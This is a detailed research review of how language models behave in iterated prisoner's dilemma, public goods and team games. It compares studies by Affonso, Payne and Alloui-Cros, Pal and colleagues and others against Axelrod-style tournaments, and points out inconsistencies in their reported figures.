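The two response rates are more useful for working out how an opponent should treat each model. Suppose that a model's chance of cooperating depends only on the opponent's previous move and stays the same throughout the game. This ignores the first and last rounds, the model's own previous move, and any differences between the ten games behind the rates. Call the chance of cooperation *a* after the opponent cooperates and *b* after it defects. At the standard payoffs, an opponent then averages:

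- 3*a* per round by always cooperating
- 5*b* + (1 − *b*) = 1 + 4*b* by always defecting
- (3*b* + 1 + 4*a*)/2 by alternating, because each cooperation follows a defection and each defection follows a cooperation

Under this assumption, no other plan beats the best of these three in a long game.

| Model | Always cooperate | Always defect | Alternate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | **2.78** | 1.18 | 2.42 |
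| GPT-4o Mini | 2.02 | 1.73 | **2.12** |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 0.43 | **1.89** | 1.12 |

Claude Opus 4.6 makes cooperation worthwhile for its opponent. An opponent that cooperates instead of defecting loses at most 1.93 points in that round and gains at least 2.65 in the next, because Opus 4.6 becomes much more likely to cooperate. Opus 4.6 also benefits, averaging 3.14 points against an opponent that always cooperates.

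GPT-4o Mini cooperates after nearly one in five defections, so an opponent can score 0.1 points more by defecting every other round than by always cooperating. The simplifying assumption could easily account for a difference that small.

Oddly, LLaMA 3.3 70B cooperates more after its opponent defects than after its opponent cooperates, which rewards opponents for defecting. An opponent that always defects averages 1.89 points against it, compared with 0.43 for one that always cooperates. LLaMA itself averages 0.78 points against the opponent that always defects and 4.71 against the one that always cooperates.

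LLaMA's habit of rewarding defection may not be a stable trait. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), the same Llama 3.3 70B, answering without step-by-step reasoning, cooperated in 100% of prisoner's dilemma decisions at all nine history lengths tested. Different prompts and different partners could each explain some of the difference between the two results. Pooling data from different games could also create the pattern in Affonso's data. If LLaMA cooperates more in the games where its opponents defect more, it will appear to reward defection in the combined figures even if it doesn't do so within any one game.

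### How far the comparison between models holds

Affonso's ranking combines two experiments. The nine frontier models played only scripted opponents, once each per game, while the 16 cheaper models also played themselves and one another, with five trials planned for each combination. Some of those 16 defect nearly all the time, so the cheaper models faced less cooperative opponents overall.

The published counts let us estimate how much this matters. Claude Opus 4.6 was responding to a cooperative move 72% of the time, but Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the cheaper models, only 50% of the time. From round two onward, Opus 4.6 cooperated 68% of the time and Haiku 4.5 37%. If Haiku 4.5 had kept its own response rates but met as much cooperation as Opus 4.6 did, it would have cooperated 51% of the time, closing a little under half of the gap.

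This estimate is probably too high, since some of Haiku's opponents defected because Haiku had defected first. The models do still differ, since Haiku 4.5 returned cooperation 68.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 92.8%. But Affonso suggests that cooperation rises with capability among Anthropic's models based on a 30-point gap between the cheap and frontier models, and the choice of opponents may have produced a good part of that gap.

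The study's trial counts are inconsistent. It reports a total of 51,906 trials, but its methods description assigns 54,560 to the 16 cheaper models alone. The list of models shows 47,969 trials for the cheaper models and 3,937 for the frontier models, while the text gives about 3,300 for the frontier models. A note lists the sample for the last-round figures as 7 games per frontier model, but the tables show between 56 and 90.

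The tables are probably the part to trust. They are consistent with one another, since every model has exactly nine recorded responses for each ten-round game, and 56.9% matches 41 cooperative choices in 72 games. But the design required all the frontier models to play the same set of games, and the tables list 90 cooperation games for GPT-5.3 and 56 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Affonso's claims about trends need similar care. Cooperation fell eightfold from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini, from 50.3% to 6.3%, which is a large change for anyone who upgrades without checking. But Affonso warns that a business making this switch would get a model that "defects 33 times more frequently". That is impossible, because GPT-4o Mini already defected about half the time, so the rate could only about double. The 33-fold figure is the fall in cooperation from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Nano.

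Google's models appear to move the other way, with cooperation rising from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest Google model in the study, cooperated only 35.7% of the time, compared with 56.2% for Gemini 3 Pro. Affonso calls the developer the main predictor of cooperation, but knowing that a model comes from OpenAI or Google is little help in predicting how it will play. OpenAI's models range from 1.5% to 53.7% and Google's from 8.3% to 56.8%. Anthropic's six models are closer together, all between 39% and 72%.

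### Extortionate and generous partners

Most of these scripts either ignore the model or copy it. Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, used subtler partners, taken from the experiment on people that Hilbe and colleagues described. Two were extortionate and two generous. The strong extortioner holds its surplus at three times the model's, like the example from Press and Dyson, and the mild one holds it at one and a half times. The generous scripts apply the same multiples to their own shortfall from mutual cooperation. The long-run averages follow from the published rules:

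| Script | If the model always cooperates: model, script | If the model always defects: model, script |
|---|---|---|
| Strong extortion | 1.91, 3.73 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Mild extortion | 2.54, 3.31 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Mild generosity | 3.00, 3.00 | 1.57, 0.86 |
| Strong generosity | 3.00, 3.00 | 2.23, 0.69 |

Full cooperation is the best long-run reply to all four scripts. Over the 30 rounds that Jung and colleagues used, a model that always cooperated with the strong extortioner would score about 55 points on average, compared with 30 if it always defected. The models were prompted to maximise their total score.

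Jung and colleagues tested five small open models in 50 games against each script. Their main measure is the cooperation rate with generous partners minus the rate with extortionate ones, and they treat a large difference as a sign of healthy reciprocity. Among the three models that reason before answering, Qwen3-8B scored 0.53, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B 0.33 and Olmo-3-7B-Think 0.02. The two models that don't reason first scored near zero. Gemma 3 12B scored 0.07, and Llama 3.1 8B scored −0.12, which means it cooperated slightly more with extortionate partners than with generous ones. Jung and colleagues describe these two models as passively compliant and open to exploitation.

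This measure gives a low score to the best play under the models' instructions. A perfect player would cooperate with all four scripts until the last round and score close to zero. The measure makes sense as a test of whether models behave like people, who resist extortion even when doing so lowers their own payoff. However, Llama 3.1 8B's behavior should not be credited as strategy, because the model was more likely to cooperate after its opponent betrayed it than after mutual cooperation, and an opponent that always defected would profit from that.

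The study also helps explain why a model might refuse an extortioner. In written reasoning that Jung and colleagues quote, Qwen3-8B assumes that its partner cooperates with probability *p*, calculates that cooperating earns 3*p* and defecting earns 4*p* + 1, and concludes that it should defect. This is correct for a single round, but it ignores how the model's own moves affect *p*. The strong extortioner cooperates with probability 0.54 or 0.69 after the model cooperates, and never after it defects. In this example, the refusal came from a mistake about the game rather than an attempt to punish unfairness.

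Jung and colleagues then added a reminder that the best move in one round may not give the highest total. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 0.53 to 0.80, mainly because it kept cooperating with generous partners. The reminder did not fix its other mistake, which was to stop cooperating with extortioners. The summary table makes the effect look larger because it compares Qwen3-8B's score with the reminder to the average of all three reasoning models without it, 0.29.

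Larger and newer models make the same distinction more sharply. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), reasoning versions of Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 averaged 91.2% cooperation with generous partners and 17.7% with extortionate ones. If the extortionate partners followed rules like those described above, the models gave up points to avoid an unequal deal. The models also cooperated 61.9% of the time with partners of good reputation and 41.5% of the time with partners of bad reputation.

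### Does step-by-step reasoning lower cooperation?

Qwen3-8B's calculation reflects a wider worry that models which reason more will cooperate less. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) makes the fullest case for it. In its public goods game, four players each decide whether to contribute money, and the game doubles the contributions and divides them equally. Each player gets back only half of its own contribution, so it always earns more in a single round by keeping the money, although the group earns the most if everyone contributes.

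GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 single-round games when it answered directly. When Li and Shirado made it work through intermediate steps, its contribution rate fell steeply over the first five or six steps and was 33% with fifteen. Asking it to reconsider its first answer cut contributions by a similar amount. They then compared ordinary models with reasoning models from the same developers, again in single-round games. The table gives the number of cooperative choices out of 100.

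| Ordinary model → reasoning model | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 95 → 16 | 96 → 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 96 → 3 | 100 → 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 3 → 0 | 23 → 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → extended thinking | 100 → 96 | 99 → 93 |

Reasoning lowered cooperation in every row, but by different amounts. Extended thinking barely affected Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and DeepSeek-V3 rarely cooperated even without reasoning. Low cooperation is not an error if the model's aim is to earn points, because defecting in a one-round game earns more whatever the other player does.

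Li and Shirado also ran ten-round games in groups of four models. Groups of only GPT-4o earned 3,932 points on average, while groups of only o1, a reasoning model, earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on its contributions, but GPT-4o contributed less and less as the game went on, and each additional o1 reduced the group's earnings. The researchers told the models only that future interactions were uncertain, not that the game would repeat, which may have led o1 to treat each round as the last.

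*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found the same split in a public goods game where players could also enforce norms. Traditional models sustained cooperation at levels comparable to people's, while reasoning models often failed to. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), agents lost nothing by helping each other, so even a selfish player had no reason to refuse. OpenAI's o3 still planned outright defection in 39.3% of its private reasoning notes, often treating information as something to trade. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 never did so. Gemini 2.5 Pro is also a reasoning model, so reasoning alone cannot explain o3's behavior.

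By contrast, reasoning made little difference in Affonso's data on repeated games. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8% of the time without extended thinking and 39.3% with it, and the figures for Gemini 2.5 Flash were 28.5% and 26.5%. DeepSeek R1 cooperated 36.6% of the time, compared with 31.0% for V3. R1's extra cooperation came from forgiveness. It cooperated after 22.8% of defections, compared with 8.8% for V3, but was slightly less likely than V3 to return cooperation.

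Two differences between the studies could reconcile these results. Affonso told his models that they would play the same opponent for ten rounds, which gives a player who thinks ahead a reason to cooperate. His ordinary models also wrote out some reasoning before each choice, so he was comparing some reasoning with more reasoning. In Li and Shirado's study, most of the drop in GPT-4o's cooperation came in the first few reasoning steps, and Affonso's ordinary models may already have reasoned that far.

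The strongest evidence that reasoning does not simply make models selfish comes from the harmony game, in which cooperating gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other side does. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, the reasoning models cooperated every time in this game, while the ordinary models did not fully understand it. However, each reasoning model played it only once per condition. A model that follows the payoffs would cooperate in the harmony game, defect in a single-round dilemma, and cooperate in a long game with a partner that reciprocates. The small Qwen3-8B needed a reminder to cooperate in the long game. The model o3 fits this pattern worst, because it withheld help that it could have given without losing anything.

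## Tournaments and evolving populations

In a tournament, every strategy plays every other, and the total points from these games decide the ranking. A model's score against one scripted opponent shows how well it handles that opponent, while its tournament score also depends on which other strategies enter. For example, a strategy that gains points by exploiting trusting players needs some of them in the field.

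### Axelrod's tournaments

Later work is modeled on two computer tournaments run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod and described in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (Axelrod, 1984). For the first, he asked game theorists for programs to play the iterated prisoner's dilemma at the standard payoffs. He received 14 and added a program that moved at random. Each program played 200 rounds against every other and against a copy of itself. The simplest entry, tit-for-tat, won with an average of 504 points a match, four more than the runner-up.

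Tit-for-tat can never outscore its opponent in a match, so it would have come last if Axelrod had counted wins. The top eight programs were all "nice", Axelrod's word for never defecting first, and they earned about 600 points a match from one another. Tit-for-tat won on points because of its scores against two less cooperative programs, Downing and Graaskamp. It scored 597 against each, while none of the other seven got more than 433 from Graaskamp and only one got more than 309 from Downing. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) ranked the eight nice programs on their games with one another, and tit-for-tat tied for last place.

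The 62 people who entered the second tournament had seen the results of the first. Some made their programs more forgiving, and others tried to exploit forgiving programs. A program called Tester defected in the first round, cooperated if the opponent retaliated, and otherwise soon began defecting every other round. It finished only 46th, but it took many points from forgiving programs. One of these, which retaliated only after two defections in a row, would have beaten tit-for-tat in the first tournament but came 24th in the second, which tit-for-tat also won.

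Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving code to work and ran the second tournament 25,000 times with different random numbers. Tit-for-tat won 63% of the runs, and an entry by Otto Borufsen won 31%. They then added 209 strategies from a modern library. In this field of 272, Borufsen's program came 16th, ahead of tit-for-tat and every other original entry. Most of the top places went to strategies that computers had optimised by training, which cooperated with one another and exploited weaker players.

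### How selection changes the field

Axelrod also simulated what would happen if people kept resubmitting the successful programs and dropped the others. The procedure has four steps:

1. Every strategy plays every other.
2. Each strategy's average score is calculated, weighting each opponent by how common it is.
3. Each strategy's share of the population is multiplied by its score and divided by the population's average score.
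4. The new population plays again.

Suppose that the strategies always cooperate, always defect and tit-for-tat each start with a third of a large population, and that matches last ten rounds. An always-defector earns 50 points against an always-cooperator, 14 against tit-for-tat and 10 against another always-defector, for an average of 24.7. Tit-for-tat averages 23 and always cooperate averages 20. The population's average is 22.6, so always defect grows from 33.3% to 33.3 × 24.7/22.6 = 36.5%.

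| Generation | Always cooperate | Always defect | Tit-for-tat | Always defect's score | Tit-for-tat's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 24.7 | 23.0 |
| 5 | 20% | 41% | 39% | 19.5 | 21.3 |
| 10 | 14% | 26% | 60% | 17.9 | 24.6 |
| 15 | 14% | 5% | 81% | 18.7 | 28.9 |
| 20 | 14% | 1% | 86% | 18.9 | 29.9 |

Always defect does well while it has always-cooperators to exploit. By generation 5, always-cooperators are down to a fifth of the population, so defectors increasingly meet one another or tit-for-tat players, whom they can exploit only once per match. The defectors' score drops below the average, and their share of the population shrinks. The remaining always-cooperators survive because tit-for-tat has removed the defectors.

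The outcome depends on the starting mix of strategies. Without tit-for-tat, always defect takes over the whole population. When tit-for-tat and always defect are the only strategies, tit-for-tat grows only if it starts with more than one seventeenth of the population, because it needs enough copies of itself to cooperate with.

In Axelrod's simulation, Harrington, the only entry in the top 15 that was not nice, grew for about 200 generations by exploiting weaker programs. It declined as those programs died out, and was extinct by generation 1,000.

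Researchers also use other copying rules. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) treats each LLM as a strategy in a group game. A randomly chosen agent compares its payoff with another agent's and may switch to that agent's model. The chance of switching is 1/(1 + e^−d), where *d* is the other agent's lead in points, so a one-point lead gives a 73% chance. A real-world equivalent would be customers switching to a model that earned more for someone else.

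### Language models among the classic scripts

Payne and Alloui-Cros put LLM agents into evolving populations of this kind. Six of their seven tournaments began with 24 players, two each of ten classic strategies, a Google model and an OpenAI model. The models were either Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-3.5 Turbo or the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini. The seventh tournament had four players each of Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, the Bayesian player and the random script. Each tournament had five phases, and the models made 31,949 decisions in all. The prompt gave the payoffs, the match history and the chance that the match would end after each round. That chance varied between tournaments.

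| Models | Chance of ending | Gemini: final copies, cooperation | OpenAI: final copies, cooperation | Most numerous at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 10% | 2, 63.1% | 2, 80.9% | Win-stay lose-shift (6) |
| Older | 25% | 2, 47.3% | 2, 80.2% | Tit-for-tat (3) |
| Newer | 10% | 2, 85.2% | 3, 87.6% | Bayesian (7) |
| Newer | 25% | 2, 76.8% | 2, 87.1% | All equal (2) |
| Newer | 75% | 16, 2.2% | 0, 95.7% | Gemini (16) |
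| Newer, random player re-added | 10% | 3, 84.4% | 2, 87.3% | Bayesian, generous tit-for-tat (4 each) |
| Newer, with Claude | 10% | 6, 92.5% | 3, 95.7% | Gemini, Bayesian (6 each) |

Payne and Alloui-Cros emphasise that the models were almost never eliminated, but their selection rule makes this less impressive than it sounds. The rule multiplies a strategy's number of copies by the square of its score relative to the average, then rounds to a whole number. Before a final adjustment that keeps the population the same size, a strategy with two copies must score about 12% above average to gain a third and about 13% below to lose one. When the newer models played matches with a 25% chance of ending after each round, no strategy reached either threshold in any phase, and even the random script kept both copies. Payne and Alloui-Cros describe this chance of ending as a sweet spot for stability,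 but rounding may explain much of the stability. On average score, the models came between fourth and ninth of the twelve strategies in the first six tournaments.

The 75% tournament is the exception. Matches there lasted 1.33 rounds on average, which left little time to retaliate, so defecting was the best reply to every script. Gemini 2.5 Flash defected almost every time. GPT-4o mini cooperated almost every time and was gone by the third phase. Besides Gemini, only suspicious tit-for-tat survived, which defects first and then copies its opponent's previous move. These two strategies defect against each other and against themselves, so by the end nearly every move would have earned 1 point. The strategies Gemini exploited had died out, as Harrington's had, but here no reciprocators were left to replace it.

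The difference between a 10% and a 25% chance of the game ending after each round is harder to interpret. At 25%, full cooperation is still the best reply to both tit-for-tat and grim trigger, so a well-informed player had no reason to defect more against those two. Payne and Alloui-Cros nevertheless regard Gemini's lower cooperation at 25% as rational adaptation and criticize GPT-4o mini for not doing the same.

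### What the fingerprints imply

Payne and Alloui-Cros describe each model as if it were a memory-one strategy, leaving out the opening move. They estimate its probability of cooperating after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round, and call these four probabilities its strategic fingerprint. The figures below come from the tournament that included models from all three developers, and each outcome is written with the player's own move first.

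| Player | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.2% | 9.1% | 15.9% | 15.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.6% | 47.3% | 32.3% | 16.3% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 98.7% | 62.6% | 64.7% | 39.7% |
| Bayesian | 99.6% | 3.6% | 48.0% | 3.5% |

All four nearly always continued mutual cooperation, but they differed in what they did after a defection. Claude 3 Haiku cooperated again after most of the rounds in which its opponent had exploited it, while Gemini did so after fewer than one in ten.

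If each model kept to these rates through a long match, an opponent that always defected against Gemini 2.5 Flash would average 1.57 points a round, and one that always cooperated would average 2.86. Against GPT-4o mini, the averages would be 1.94 for defecting and 2.96 for cooperating. Against Claude 3 Haiku, defecting would score higher, at 3.06 to 2.94, so its forgiveness would remove the incentive to cooperate. The rates are averages over several kinds of opponent, and Claude might have stopped forgiving one that never cooperated. Still, Claude finished ahead of GPT-4o mini in a field with no persistent defector, so its ranking is little guide to how it would do if one entered.

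### Reasoning or recall

Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that the models reasoned about the game and did not simply reproduce text from their training data. Reproduction is an obvious concern because that data includes decades of writing on Axelrod's tournaments.

They first argue that a model could not have memorised these matches, because the random player, the uncertain ending and the rival LLMs made each one new. That rules out recalling a particular game, but a model can still recall a general rule such as "cooperate first, then copy" and apply it to an opponent that nobody has written about. The tit-for-tat script follows that rule without any reasoning, and it kept at least two copies in every tournament it entered except the 75% one.

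They also argue that models trained on the same literature should have played alike if they were only recalling it. However, the developers trained their models differently, so similar texts may have produced different habits. GPT-4o mini's cooperation in matches of one or two rounds looks more like a habit than a calculation.

The third argument rests on the explanations the models wrote before each move. Two LLMs classified a sample of 3,194 and found that Gemini mentioned the match's length in about 95% of its explanations and the OpenAI models in about 76% of theirs. After a defection, GPT-4o mini and its predecessor retaliated 76% of the time when they discussed the opponent and never when they didn't. This correlation is weak evidence that discussing the opponent caused the retaliation, because a model that has already decided to retaliate will naturally mention the opponent.

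Mistakes are more informative about whether the written reasoning influences the move. In the 75% tournament, Gemini once miscalculated the expected length of a match as four rounds and decided to cooperate. In the sampled explanations from that tournament, this was the only time Gemini considered the length and still cooperated. Payne and Alloui-Cros reasonably infer that the written calculation influenced the move. But in the same explanation Gemini recommended tit-for-tat by name, said it had proved highly effective, and praised it as nice, retaliatory and forgiving. Axelrod used the same terms in the same order, so the model was also reasoning with remembered material.

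The best evidence for reasoning is that Gemini 2.5 Flash's cooperation rate fell from 77% to 2% when only one number in the prompt changed. Even if its training data included the advice to defect in a single-round game, the model still had to work out that a 75% chance of ending makes the game almost a single round. The prompts used the standard payoffs and the usual letters C and D, which made the game easy to recognise, so a better test would use payoffs for which the textbook advice is wrong.

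### A larger field and a change of opponent

Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025) at Microsoft pitted LLM agents against 240 classical strategies in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*. Matches lasted 50 rounds or had a 5% chance of ending after each round, and the researchers repeated each pairing 20 times. They report that the models matched or outperformed the best classical strategies, such as tit-for-tat. They don't name the models, so readers can't tell which versions produced the result. Tit-for-tat may also be a weak benchmark, since it finished outside the top 16 of the 272 strategies that Knight and colleagues assembled.

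Singh and colleagues also changed the opponent's strategy partway through a match. When a cooperative opponent began to defect, the models' cooperation immediately fell by around 20% and then slowly recovered. The researchers treat this recovery as successful adaptation. But if the new opponent kept defecting, the model lost a point each time it cooperated, so the right response was to keep defecting.

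The comparison with people is unreliable because it involved only ten participants and the paper reports the outcome inconsistently. According to the abstract, the models rival or surpass people, but according to the introduction, they adapt more slowly. In the results table, the models recover faster, in 3.7 rounds compared with 5.4 for people. According to the conclusion, people cooperated more after the switch, but the table shows cooperation rates of 62.3% for people and 66.8% for the models.

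Some of the payoffs also look impossible. Against opponents that never switched, the models reportedly cooperated in 81.4% of rounds and averaged 4.25 points a round. A player earns at most 3 points when it cooperates and 5 when it defects, so a player that cooperated that often could average at most 3.37. Unless the two figures cover different rounds, at least one of them is wrong.

### Competing teams

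The players in the tournaments so far all acted for themselves. *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (Tonini and Galke, 2025) put players in teams to test a theory that people cooperate most when repeated meetings are combined with rivalry between groups. Six copies of one model played in each tournament. In the first condition, there were no teams and each player tried to maximise its own score. In the second, two teams of three played only against their rivals, and each player tried to maximise its team's score. In the third, players met both teammates and rivals, and tried to maximise both their own score and their team's. The prompts called the moves "action a" and "action b", and players could leave a match early. The table gives cooperation rates over five tournaments per condition.

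| Model | No teams | Rivals only | Teammates and rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 22% | 23% | 32% |
| Phi-4 reasoning | 21% | 13% | 43% |
| Cogito 14B | 50% | 59% | 55% |

Rivalry alone did not make Qwen3 more cooperative, and it made Phi-4 less so. Both models cooperated most in the third condition, mainly with their teammates. Tonini and Galke conclude that an outside rival strengthens cooperation within the group.

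The team goal could produce this result without a rival team. Two teammates who both cooperate add 6 points to the team's total, compared with 5 if one defects and 2 if both do. A player trying to maximize the total should therefore cooperate with a teammate whatever the teammate does, so the game between them is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. A tournament with only one team and a shared score would show whether rivalry has any additional effect.

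First-round cooperation is harder to explain this way. It was also highest in the third condition, at 39% for Qwen3 and 43% for Phi-4, compared with 27% and 29% without teams, even though the prompt hid the opponent's identity and team in the first round of a match. But two of each player's five opponents in that condition were teammates, so cooperating with an unknown opponent was more likely to help the team than in the other conditions. The confidence intervals also overlap slightly. Cogito cooperated most when it met only rivals, which helped the other side. Tonini and Galke suspect that it understood the game less well, since it did worse on their questions about the rules and the opponent.

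### Where the rankings agree

In long matches against mixed opponents, strategies that open with cooperation and retaliate when exploited tend to last, whether they are scripts or LLMs. The random player came last in Axelrod's first tournament and died out in all three of Payne and Alloui-Cros's 10% tournaments in which it was not repeatedly re-added. The rest of the ranking changes with the conditions. GPT-4o mini finished with more copies than Gemini 2.5 Flash in the ordinary 10% tournament, but with fewer when the random player was repeatedly re-added. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each condition only once, so chance could account for a difference of one copy.

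Differences between models in forgiveness and exploitation seem to be real. *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* reports marked differences between model families, and a method that uses only five to ten test scenarios to predict about half of the variation in a model's other choices. But different versions of the same developer's models can play differently. *Do LLMs Possess Strategic Intelligence?* describes evolutionary tournaments with 28 agents: 12 LLMs from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral, 13 classic strategies and three learning algorithms that adapt as they play. Most of the LLMs kept cooperating even when matches were short. Only OpenAI's GPT-5-mini adjusted well to the length of the match, whereas in Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments Google's model had adjusted and OpenAI's had not.

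Unconditional trust in very short games may also be becoming less common. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that recent models consistently defect in single-round social dilemmas, with or without step-by-step reasoning. An exploiter would find fewer victims in a population of such models than among GPT-4o mini agents.

Selection can act on strategies as well as on whole models. The strategies may be written in advance, as in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026), or rewritten by models in each generation. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) summarises one such experiment with rewritten strategies, by Vallinder and Hughes, in which agents decided over ten generations how much to give one another. Each time, the better-scoring half survived and advised the newcomers, who then wrote their own strategies. Cooperation rose among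 agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell among those built on GPT-4o and did not reliably rise among those built on Gemini 1.5. Selection may not have caused these changes, because a model might drift toward generosity or selfishness whenever it rewrites a strategy. A control group in which survival does not depend on score would separate the effect of selection from that of drift.

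## Whole strategies, elicited or written as programs

If both models cooperate throughout a game, the record doesn't show how either would respond to a betrayal. A complete strategy also covers situations that never came up, so a researcher can calculate how it would do against any opponent. Researchers have tried to get complete strategies by asking models what they would do in every situation, inferring strategies from game logs, and having models write their strategies as programs.

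### Asking about every situation

Pal and colleagues described one previous round to a model and asked for its next move. The prompt gave the standard payoffs, called the options L and R, and asked for a single letter with no explanation. Each model answered 50 times for the opening round and 50 times for each possible outcome of the previous round. The table gives the number of cooperative answers, with the model's own move first in each outcome.

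| Model | Opening | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD | Closest known strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | Forgiver |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 27 | 50 | Between Forgiver and win-stay lose-shift |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50 | 50 | 13 | 49 | 28 | Generous tit-for-tat |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41 | 50 | 0 | 1 | 21 | Win-stay lose-shift |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Grim trigger |

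These differences would not have shown up in ordinary games. When Pal and colleagues had the same models play one another and told them the game would last at least ten rounds, every model cooperated in every round.

Against an opponent that always defects, Claude's strategy, Forgiver, plays like this:

| Round | Forgiver | Defector | Forgiver's points | Defector's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | D | 0 | 5 |
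| 2 | D | D | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | C | D | 0 | 5 |
| 4 | D | D | 1 | 1 |

Forgiver retaliates once, then cooperates again, and the cycle repeats. Forgiver's average drops from 3 points a round to 0.5, while the defector averages 3, the same as it would earn by cooperating. Two Forgivers are therefore in equilibrium in an endless game.

That changes if the game may end after any round. As with win-stay lose-shift, the defector earns 5 points before it earns 1, so it gains if the game stops in between. If the game has a 1% chance of stopping after each round, a defector expects 301 points in total and a cooperator 300. This one-point gain breaks the equilibrium, but the effect on Forgiver is larger, since it expects about 50 points against the defector instead of 300.

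Pal and colleagues report that all five strategies are partners in an endless game, but they use a weaker definition than the one Hilbe, Traulsen and Sigmund introduced in 2015. Pal and colleagues' definition requires a partner to cooperate fully with a copy of itself and to prevent any opponent from earning more against it than that copy does. Under the 2015 definition, a partner must also protect its own score, which Forgiver fails to do.

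### One round of history or two

Pal and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the last two rounds in the prompt, which raised the number of situations from five to 21. Some answers changed completely. Claude always cooperated when the prompt showed only a round of mutual cooperation, but it always defected when the prompt also showed that the opponent had exploited it in the round before that.

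The published counts are enough to calculate an always-defector's average payoff per round against each model in a long game. Mutual cooperation would earn each player 3 per round.

| Model | One round in the prompt | Two rounds in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.00 | 2.33 |
| GPT-5 | 3.00 | 2.33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.72 | **3.67** |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.18 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o | 1.00 | 1.00 |

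When Claude sees the last two rounds, it retaliates twice before cooperating again, which makes defection a losing strategy. Llama becomes easier to exploit. It cooperates unless the opponent has exploited it twice in a row, so a persistent defector gets two rounds of 5 points for every round of 1. A researcher who used only the first prompt would conclude that Claude is easier to exploit than Llama, but the second prompt gives the opposite result.

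The method therefore gives a complete strategy for a particular prompt, and a model that can see a whole game may follow a different strategy. Repeating each question 50 times doesn't help much with this. Pal and colleagues set the models to answer as predictably as possible, so identical answers mostly reflect that setting.

Pal and colleagues also ran a tournament among the one-round strategies for each of 15 versions of the experiment. Claude's strategy won 12 of the 15 and never finished below third. Forgiver recovers well from an isolated defection. If Gemini opens by defecting, GPT-4o's grim trigger never cooperates with it again, whereas Forgiver cooperates two rounds later, and Gemini responds by cooperating about 42% of the time. But none of the tournaments included a strategy that always defects, which is the opponent that hurts Forgiver most.

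### Changing the stopping probability and the payoffs

A player that understands the game should be less forgiving when the game is likely to be shorter, because there is less future cooperation to protect. Pal and colleagues added a line to the prompt with the chance that the game would end after each round (1%, 10%, 20% or 50%).

Claude's answers stayed the same whatever the chance of the game stopping. When that chance was 50%, a player who always defects would score 7.3 points on average against Forgiver and a cooperator only 6, so Claude's strategy had become clearly exploitable. GPT-5 did adapt, returning to cooperation after exploiting its opponent in 43 of 50 answers when the chance of stopping was 1%, but in only 9 when it was 50%. Gemini also became more cautious, opening with cooperation less often as the game got shorter.

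Llama played grim trigger, or something very close to it, at all four settings. Grim trigger is an equilibrium strategy at each of them, though only just at 50%, where defecting and cooperating against it both earn 6 points on average. GPT-5 and Gemini did not play equilibrium strategies at any setting. Whether a strategy is an equilibrium is therefore poor evidence of whether the model worked anything out, since Llama came closest to the theory while ignoring the setting, and GPT-5 and Gemini responded to it sensibly.

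How often GPT-4o cooperated after mutual defection rose and fell with no clear pattern, and the study's figures for it conflict. At a 1% chance of stopping, the raw counts show 17 cooperative answers out of 50 (34%), but the list of estimated strategies gives 82%, or 41 out of 50. Gemini's figures also differ between the two lists, while those for the other three models match.

In another set of experiments, players earned 10 points each for mutual cooperation and *x* each for mutual defection. A player who defected against a cooperator got 10 + *x*, and the cooperator got 0. The larger *x* is, the more a player gives up by cooperating. Against Forgiver, a persistent defector alternates between 10 + *x* and *x*, averaging 5 + *x*, which is more than the 10 points from cooperating when *x* is above 5. Claude still gave the Forgiver answers at every value of *x* up to 9. At 9, a persistent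 defector would average 14 points against Claude, and Claude would average 4.5 points.

The other models mostly cooperated less as *x* rose. Gemini opened with cooperation in all 50 answers when *x* was 3 and in only 5 when it was 9. Llama's answers showed no clear trend. At *x* = 10, mutual defection and mutual cooperation have the same payoff, but Llama still cooperated after 47 of 50 betrayals.

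### Ten rounds with a known end

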